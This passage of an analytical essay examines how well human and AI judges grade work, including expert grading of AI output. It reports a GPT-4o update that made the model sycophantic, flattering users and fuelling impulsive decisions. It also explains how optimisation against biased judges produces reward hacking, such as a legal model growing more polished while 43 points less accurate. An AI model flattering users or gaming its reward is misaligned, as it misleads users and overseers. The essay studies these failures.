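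Some of the clearest measurements of shared error come from AI judges on tasks with an answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models choosing the better of two answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

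Kohli roughly estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent judges on such tasks, although the estimate treats the people's own majority answer as correct. Experts who trained in the same field might share more errors than these people did.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Judges can also pick the better of two works instead of scoring each one. The usual way to turn such choices into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each work a strength q and assumes that

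P(A beats B) = q_A / (q_A + q_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most likely. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. The model can therefore rank works that nobody has compared directly. It assumes that all the judges use one scale of quality, which is doubtful if some want rigour and others want originality.

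A harsh judge and a lenient one can agree on which of two items is better even if they would score them differently. One person's use of a scale can also change from day to day, even after careful training, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017).

However, choosing the better of two items gives less information than scoring both accurately, because it doesn't show how much better the winner is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons across a variety of tasks. But comparisons gave better estimates only when their lower noise made up for the lost information.

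Combining comparisons from several judges can bring only modest gains over one judge's direct scores. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), AI models acted as judges and predicted people's emotional ratings of news posts. A scale built from five models' comparisons ordered pairs of posts correctly 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than one model's direct scores did. Part of that gain came from using five models, since the five-model scale also beat single models' comparisons by up to 2 points.

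Comparing proposals might help grant reviewers less. It removes the effect of some reviewers scoring more harshly than others, but correcting for harshness reduced disagreement among the Norwegian reviewers by only about 1.5%. Comparison doesn't remove differences in taste, and two designers comparing the same phone screens agreed only 62% of the time.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. A funder with 100 proposals has 4,950 possible pairs, though it can skip most of them by choosing informative ones. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out that the better of two works may still be poor. A funder that needs both a minimum standard and an order can ask for scores and then a ranking. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two, which helps when many proposals have tied scores.

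### Structured criteria and a delayed verdict

In a structured judgment, experts score a few criteria separately, using the evidence for each, and give an overall verdict only at the end. This is meant to prevent the halo effect, where an early impression influences later judgments. A reviewer who likes a proposal from the first page may score its methods, team and impact highly, so that all three scores reflect only that first impression.

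Kahneman designed a procedure of this kind for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance much better than the general impressions interviewers had relied on before. When interviewers also gave an intuitive overall score after rating the traits, it predicted performance about as well as the sum.

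Putting criteria on a form may not be enough to achieve this. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a large European Union research programme. Reviewers scored four or five criteria, which a formula combined into a total. The criterion scores still mostly reflected each reviewer's general opinion. That could be a halo effect, or strong proposals could be strong in every respect.

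A funder could go further by having reviewers score one criterion for every proposal before starting the next, or by giving different criteria to different reviewers. Neither would help if the criteria rewarded the wrong thing.

### Discussion

When reviewers discuss a proposal, one who has spotted a fatal flaw can tell the others, but reviewers can also influence one another for reasons unrelated to the proposal.

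Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, put 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four mock panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scored half, and every member gave those applications a final score. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

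| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

After discussion, reviewers agreed with others on their own panel but not with those on other panels. One application's average score before discussion was 2.0 in one panel and 3.3 in another. Afterwards, the averages were 2.0 and 5.0.

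Pier and colleagues recorded the meetings and found that members often challenged or justified what a score meant. Each panel may therefore have developed its own understanding of the scale. The rules also pushed scores closer together, because members who hadn't read an application in depth were expected to stay within the assigned reviewers' range or announce that they had scored outside it.

The evidence that discussion drove the panels apart is weak, because it comes from only 12 applications and the increase in the spread between panels was borderline significant (p = 0.051). But two other experiments also found that discussion did little to make separate groups agree. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between two committees' scores. In Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels review the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the results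 more reliable.

Many discussions between reviewers barely change the scores. In the Marie Curie programme, the score that three reviewers agreed on in a meeting correlated at 0.957 with the average of their earlier separate scores. The two differed by 10 or more points out of 100 for only 1.5% of proposals. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

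A funder could keep the useful part of discussion by collecting private scores, letting reviewers exchange facts without revealing those scores, and then collecting private scores again. The first scores would also show how much the reviewers agreed independently.

### Training and feedback

If reviewers disagree because they use the scale differently, showing them how their scores compare with their colleagues' should help. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's own scores with the committee's, the second while there was still time to revise. The other received one report with general information about the committee.

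Reviewers who got individual feedback agreed on scores no better than those who got the general report. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal, on a ten-point scale, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. In both groups, about half of the pairs were within a point of each other. Even so, 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered a survey about the individual reports wanted them again.

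The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also received some kind of report, so their improvement could have come from the reports or from another year's experience. But the result makes sense if most disagreement concerns particular proposals, because a chart of a reviewer's average scores doesn't show the reviewer how to assess any one of them.

An earlier experiment by Sattler and colleagues had much more encouraging results, but its reviewers were matching descriptions to points on a rating scale, not reviewing proposals. Those who watched an 11-minute training video reached an ICC of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for those who received only written information. The video taught them what a "4" means, which is easier than teaching them which proposals deserve one. Teaching reviewers to give the same weight to each strength and weakness of a proposal would raise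 agreement even if the weights were wrong.

### Finding good judges without an answer key

Some judges deserve more weight than others, and their pattern of agreement can reveal which. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979.

1. Take the majority verdict on each work as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with those answers.
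3. Recalculate the probable answers, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Judges' accuracy can sometimes be estimated from how often they agree, even when the right answers are unknown. In one example, three judges accept or reject the same papers, each is equally accurate on good and bad ones, and their errors are independent. Ana agrees with Ben and with Cal on 58% of papers each, while Ben and Cal agree on 52%. If p is a judge's chance of being right and a = 2p − 1, two judges agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. The product of the a values is therefore 0.16 for Ana and either of the others, and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. So a² for Ana is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which makes her right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. If good and bad papers are equally common, Ana is right in four out of five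 cases where both of the others disagree with her.

Three judges who are mostly wrong can agree with each other as often as three who are mostly right, so the calculation has to assume that judges generally do better than chance. It also assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose three of five judges always accept fluent papers and reject clumsy ones, which makes them right 60% of the time. The other two judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. The three always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the two better judges at 56%, which is how often each agrees with the majority.

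Kohli tested the method on the nine AI judges. On one set of 1,000 questions it was right 70.7% of the time, worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. On another it improved accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting the models by their known accuracy reached 72.2% on the first set, so better estimates of each model's accuracy would have helped very little there.

### Paying for honesty and finding informed minorities

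Experts may also hide what they think, for example to avoid offending a powerful colleague. A funder can't reward correct answers if it doesn't know them, and rewarding agreement would encourage experts to guess the popular view. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer.

Suppose an editor asks 100 mathematicians whether a theorem is new. Seventy say yes, and they expect 10% of the group to say no. The other thirty say no because they know of an obscure earlier proof. They realise that few people have read it, so they expect 30% to say no.

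On average, the group predicts that 16% will say "no" (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%), but 30% do, which makes "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 that a group should choose this answer instead of the majority's. It is correct here because the informed minority knows what the majority believes as well as what it has read itself, which the majority doesn't know.

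The truth serum pays each person according to two things:

- **Their answer.** This part is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric average). It is +0.77 for "no" and −0.18 for "yes".
- **Their prediction.** This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is 0 for those who said no and −0.15 for those who said yes.

The method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so their own opinion is the one most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, update them rationally on what they privately know, and expect the others to be honest. If they expect the others to lie, the method may reward lying.

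The surprisingly popular rule also assumes that people answer honestly, start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. Across 490 questions, including dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and estimates of art prices, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote, but those questions had right answers. If thirty mathematicians wrongly believed that they had seen an earlier proof, and knew that others hadn't heard of it, the numbers would be the same as if they were right, and the rule would choose the wrong answer. It also fails when everyone makes the same mistake, because nobody gives the right answer.

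### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but would inflate their scores if a conference asked them to rate their own work. Weijie Su's *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021) proposes asking authors only to rank their papers. The "isotonic mechanism" then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible, measured by squared distance, to fit the ranking. For example, if an author's four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3 and the author ranks the third above the second, both get 5.5 and the other scores stay the same.

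Su proved that authors do best by ranking honestly, but the proof in the later *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* assumes that authors' total benefit is an additive convex function of their scores, which roughly means that each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A fixed cutoff breaks this assumption. Suppose a conference accepts papers scoring 6 or more, and an author has a strong paper with an 8 and a weak one with a 5. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted, but ranking the weak paper first gives both the average score of 6.5, so both get in.

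*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested the mechanism with rankings from 1,342 authors. The researchers adjusted one randomly chosen review score per paper and checked whether this brought it closer to the average of the paper's other scores. For authors with two papers, the estimated squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17. For the two authors with 17 papers each, it fell from 2.16 to 1.00.

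This shows that rankings reduce noise in a single review. The gain would probably be smaller for an average of several reviews, which is already less noisy. The test also can't detect a bias that all the reviewers share, because it uses their average opinion as the target. The finding that authors' favourites are later cited more is better evidence that rankings contain information that reviewers miss. In both cases, the authors knew their rankings would not affect decisions.

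Critics also object that the mechanism helps prolific authors most. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply that a conference can divide an author's long list of submissions by topic and have the author rank the papers within each group. This spreads the benefit more evenly and still cuts the squared error by about 21%. Only 24% of authors at the 2023 conference had more than one submission, but 77% of papers had at least one such author. Su, Zhang and colleagues concede that authors could learn to manipulate the system over several years, or favour a graduating student's paper.

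ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, uses the rankings cautiously. It tells area chairs how far the ranking-adjusted score differs from the reviewers' score, but not which is higher. The chair can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. In May 2026, Su and colleagues reported that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the rankings to help choose award winners, which would give authors a stronger reason to rank their papers dishonestly.

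### Which methods can reduce shared bias

Most of these methods reduce noise. To correct an error that most judges share, a method has to bring in information that the majority lacks or ignores.

| Method | Noise it can reduce | When it could reduce shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Any errors that judges don't share | Only if it adds judges with different errors |
| Comparing | Differences in harshness and drifting scales | It can't if judges prefer the wrong work |
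| Structured criteria | Inconsistent weights and halo effects | If the criteria draw attention to neglected evidence |
| Discussion | Differences within a panel | If a member reveals a fact that changes the others' minds |
| Training | Different uses of the scale | If the trainers know which cues mislead judges |
| Dawid-Skene | Errors of less accurate judges | It can't, and may give biased judges more weight |
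| Surprisingly popular rule | Not designed for this | If an informed minority knows what the majority believes |
| Authors' rankings | Random errors in review scores | If authors rank honestly and know what reviewers miss |

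## What happens when experts grade AI work

Much of the work AI models do has no answer key, so developers ask experienced professionals to grade it. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and journalism, write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and each task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

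The graders rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in 2025, as better than or equal to the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### How far the graders agree

Two experts grading the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half credit when one chose a winner and the other called it a tie. Two graders who picked the winner by coin toss would score 50%, and two who picked "AI", "human" or "tie" at random would score 56%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.42 with the 50% baseline and 0.34 with the 56% baseline. It can't be above 0.42, because no mix of verdicts brings chance agreement below 50%. After this correction, these professionals agreed only slightly more than the designers who compared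 AI-made phone screens.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-5 to grade the work. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. They describe this as within 5% of human agreement. But chance agreement is 50%, so the model was 15.7 points above chance and the experts were 20.8, which puts the model only about three-quarters as far above chance. The model also agreed with experts less often when grading the work of OpenAI's own strong models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers.

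Experts agreed most often about the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Experts are also more likely to agree by chance when most verdicts go the same way. As models approach professional quality, both effects fade, so we should expect experts to agree less.

AI judges may agree with each other more than experts do. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three small models judge AI work on GDPval tasks, and each pair of models agreed 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, though the measure isn't quite the same as the one for the experts. AI judges often share errors, so higher agreement wouldn't be evidence that the models judged better.

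### What a score means when graders disagree

Suppose one of the two pieces of work is always better, there are no ties, and all comparisons are equally hard. Two independent graders who agree 71% of the time must then each be right about 82% of the time. The table shows what these graders would report.

| Tasks on which the AI's work is really better | AI win rate with one grader per comparison | AI win rate with a majority vote of three graders |
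|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |

Random grading errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so a weak model looks better than it is and a very strong one looks worse. More tasks make the win rate more precise but don't remove this distortion. A majority vote of three graders on each comparison removes about half of it. If graders make errors equally often for every model, the models will still rank in the right order.

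The disagreement could also be legitimate. Perhaps 82% of accountants prefer one report and 18% the other because they want different things from a report. The win rate would then need no correction, but a rate of 48% would be the chance that a randomly chosen expert likes the AI's work at least as much as the human's, not the share of tasks the AI does properly.

Neither reading accounts for preferences that the experts share. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating accurately, so the ranking depends partly on how much graders care about appearance. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how its files looked, raised its win rate by five points. This may be a real improvement, since clients care about broken slides, but an expert who spends an hour grading seven hours'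 worth of work will notice a broken slide more easily than a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet.

### Trained and general readers of AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) compared expert and lay judgments of the same AI writing. Writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

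When the models had only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. General readers were more favourable to the AI. Chakrabarty then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the works of one author at a time. Both groups now preferred the AI's passages to the human ones, general readers by a wider margin.

The trained readers may have changed their verdict because fine-tuning removed clichés that they notice and general readers don't. Or they may have recognised the prompted passages as AI writing and marked them down for it. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so the first comparison may not have been blind. Researchers could separate the two explanations by labelling some of the human passages as AI and seeing whether their ratings fell.

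On either explanation, the experts' low opinion of AI prose applied only to the prose they had been shown, and changing the training method reversed it. The reversal doesn't show that the models write better than trained novelists. The human writers were imitating someone else, which they don't usually do, and a 450-word passage is weak evidence of whether a writer can sustain a novel. Also, no later outcome could settle whether the trained or the general readers were right about the passages.

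### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas can be tested later by carrying them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for getting better results from language models through prompting.

An earlier study compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without knowing the source of each idea, 79 expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their preferred topics and were then randomly given a human or an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote it up as a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, rated the papers and the code.

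The table gives average ratings out of 10 for the 19 human and 24 AI ideas. The "effectiveness" ratings were forecasts before the experiments and judgments of the results afterwards.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
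| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas started with higher scores than human ideas on all four ratings, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all four. The final differences are uncertain, though. Most are statistically significant if every review counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent. None is significant when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score.

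This study comes closer than any other here to a direct test of taste on AI output. The experts rated the ideas before anyone knew the results. Si and colleagues picked at random which ideas to carry out, so the study includes ideas that reviewers disliked, which most studies of grants and start-ups leave out. Random selection also rules out a common reason for falling scores. If they had picked the highest-rated ideas, some would have been rated highly by luck and scored lower in any second round.

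The results for individual ideas are more discouraging than the averages. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Neither can be distinguished from zero, and the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in the ratings would limit the correlation even if the reviewers had perfect judgment. If the average ratings in both rounds had a reliability of 0.6, for example, the limit would be 0.6. The correlation for AI ideas is well below that, so the first reviewers probably had little ability to tell which AI ideas would turn out well.

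Their comments suggest why. Many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they rated it. One wrote that a paper would be worthy of any conference if its experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures, which they had rarely mentioned before. Six of the AI ideas also called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. However, leaving out those six ideas doesn't shrink the gap.

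The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. The first reviewers may have mistaken unfamiliar wording for originality. Or disappointing results may have lowered the later reviewers' opinion of everything about the paper (a halo effect). Changes in an idea's novelty rating correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall rating, which is consistent with a halo effect but doesn't prove it.

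The second-round ratings aren't ground truth either. They came from the same kind of expert, so a bias that persists after experts see experimental results would affect both rounds. But the second group had evidence that the first lacked. If we trust the second group more, we should conclude that the first shared a bias in favour of AI ideas, which a larger panel wouldn't have removed.

### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

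Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade research that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power, and told it to write a conference paper. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper. These graders had spent months on the question, so they knew far more about it than a typical conference reviewer.

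Both graders rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a six-point scale. The graders said the agents had chosen their data poorly, drawn conclusions that didn't follow and written almost unreadable prose. After a few failed attempts to detect a problem from a model's internal signals, one agent concluded that no such signal could work. Its grader called this "a huge leap".

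The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Only one person graded each paper, so the study can't show how much two such experts would agree. But some faults are easy to confirm. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example, and would have been rejected without review. Evidence from peer review also suggests that experts are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, so a clear rejection is more trustworthy than a narrow acceptance would have been.

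As in the study by Si and colleagues, the ideas looked better than the finished work. Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting ones, which a reviewer who saw only the plans would have missed.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. Their verdicts were milder, usually "weak reject", and they listed the most damaging problems alongside many trivial ones. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, because the study had no good paper to test them on. The human graders might have done so too, for the same reason.

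### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Code that passes automated tests may still be hard to read or maintain. Open-source projects therefore have maintainers, experienced programmers who decide which changes ("patches") to accept. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' judgment with automated tests. It asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests of a well-known coding benchmark.

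METR had maintainers review AI patches mixed with 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. After allowing for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The AI systems in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt at each patch, while human programmers usually revise their code after comments.

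The 68% resembles the result of the experiment in which journals rejected articles they had already published. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests they mostly agreed that the patches were nearly good enough and differed over the final details.

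METR corrected for maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. This works if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose 30% of a model's patches are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They will accept 27% of all the patches, and the correction will raise that to 40%, above the true 30%. The 68% is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

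Software maintainers can't review every patch from every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at the coding company Cognition tried to put maintainers' judgment into written criteria. More than 20 maintainers created coding tasks and listed what would make them accept or reject a solution, each spending over 40 hours per task. Automated tests and a language model then check each patch against the list, and a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

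One task requires all of a program's warnings to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the patch fails the maintainers' list because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A rule like this turns part of the maintainers' taste into a clear test, at least for one task.

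The people who write such lists test them by trying to get a high score with a deliberately bad solution, then seeing whether a good but unusual solution fails. This can reveal loopholes and overly strict rules, but not whether another maintainer would want the same rules. METR's results suggest that many would disagree on the details. The most direct check would be to have other maintainers judge a sample of patches without seeing the scores.

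Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter standards in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. An acceptable patch can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't acceptance rates. SWE-2 led Grok 4.7 by 2.4 points on the earlier version but trailed it by 4.7 points on the new one. Either harder tasks or different standards could explain this reversal.

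In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians similarly write criteria for a good reply to each of 5,000 conversations about health, and a language model checks replies against them. OpenAI reported that this model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but it can't resolve physicians' disagreements about what a good reply contains.

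### When the experts' answers were wrong

Experts can also underrate AI work by mistake. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations and their answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more answers as wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in all of these cases. Established tests can have this problem too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

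The specialists could find their own errors because the tasks had clear right answers. Someone can check the steps of a calculation, and an expert who sees the mistake will usually admit it. But the specialists had a reason to look again only when the model's answer differed from theirs. If a specialist and the model had made the same error, the answer would have counted as correct.

When a referee wrongly dismisses an AI's research plan, the plan may contain no step that someone could recheck, and it may never be carried out. Nobody knows how often this happens. This is a reason to be cautious about Chandra and colleagues' view that AI agents lack taste in physics. They say that agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They describe this as an impression from experience that they can't quantify, and acknowledge that other researchers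 may have seen something different.

### Testers who felt that something was off

Expert impressions can nevertheless pick up something that measurements miss. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

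OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the update's release, the company's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

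The testers' unease fits the definition of taste, because they noticed a problem but couldn't say exactly what it was. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The A/B test missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the update, so the training had the same weakness.

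This is a single case, and we know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers doubt 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones. Fewer than a third of their doubts would be justified, but an update they doubted would still be about three times as likely as average to have a serious fault. That would be a good reason to investigate the update before release, though not always to cancel the release.

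OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests look good. This could prevent a similar failure, but it will make the testers' judgment harder to evaluate, because nobody will find out how a blocked update would have behaved with millions of users. OpenAI could still learn something about their judgment by recording their doubts about the updates it does release.

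## What optimisation does to an imperfect judge

A judge may rank human work well and still give scores that are a poor target for training an AI system. People write papers to solve a problem, win a job or please a supervisor, and few know exactly what their referees like. Training a model on referees' scores makes it more likely to produce whatever scored well, whether or not the work is good. Over many rounds, the model can find kinds of work that the referees never saw in human submissions, and on which nobody has tested their judgment.

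The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring drafts more often. Experts are too slow to score millions of drafts, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning that uses such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

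### When the judge is only noisy

Suppose a judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.58, the ceiling for one journal reviewer of average reliability. If quality and the judge's errors follow bell curves and are independent, then

expected quality of the winning draft = 0.58 × expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve

The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

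| Drafts | Expected quality with a perfect judge | Expected quality with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.25 |

This judge would need nearly 70,000 drafts to do as well as a perfect judge does with 100. The winning draft's score also overstates its quality, because only about a third of its lead over the average draft reflects quality and the rest is luck. But more drafts always help. With 100 drafts, averaging the scores of three such judges raises the winner's expected quality from 1.46 to 1.95.

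If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that it occasionally makes enormous ones, generating more drafts can stop improving the one it picks. Among thousands of drafts, the judge's pick is probably the one it overrated most, and the expected quality of that pick falls back towards the average.

A wider spread of scores for bad work is enough to cause trouble, even with bell-shaped scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, sampling helps at first and then hurts, because the very highest scores go to wrong answers. With μ for the average scores and σ for the standard deviations, the turning point is roughly

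n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.3 points larger, the turning point is at about 260 answers. If that difference in standard deviation is 0.4 points, the turning point is at about 23 answers.

### When the judges share a bias

Now suppose the judges make no random errors but all like polish. A writer has one unit of effort and spends a share s on substance and the rest on polish. The true value of the work is √s, so each extra bit of effort on substance adds less than the one before. The judges see

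√s + b√(1 − s)

where b is the weight they give to polish. Their score is highest when s = 1/(1 + b²).

| Weight on polish (b) | Effort spent on substance | True value | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.45 | 2.24 |

With b = 2, optimisation more than doubles the score and more than halves the value.

The same judges could rank human work perfectly, whatever b is, if human authors all divide their effort in the same way and differ only in how hard they work. Authors who work harder would then produce both more substance and more polish. A study of human submissions would find perfect agreement and perfect predictive validity, and the bias would appear only after training.

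Adding judges with the same b doesn't change the true value, and neither does training on thousands of their verdicts. Pairing a judge who has b = 2 with one who ignores polish (b = 0) lowers the average b to 1 and raises the true value from 0.45 to 0.71.

After training, a legal model described in *Better Call Reward* (2026) was 43 percentage points less accurate on 320 test examples, but its answers looked more polished. They contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. Much of the accuracy loss came early. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the training reward rose.

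### Why optimisation first helps and then hurts

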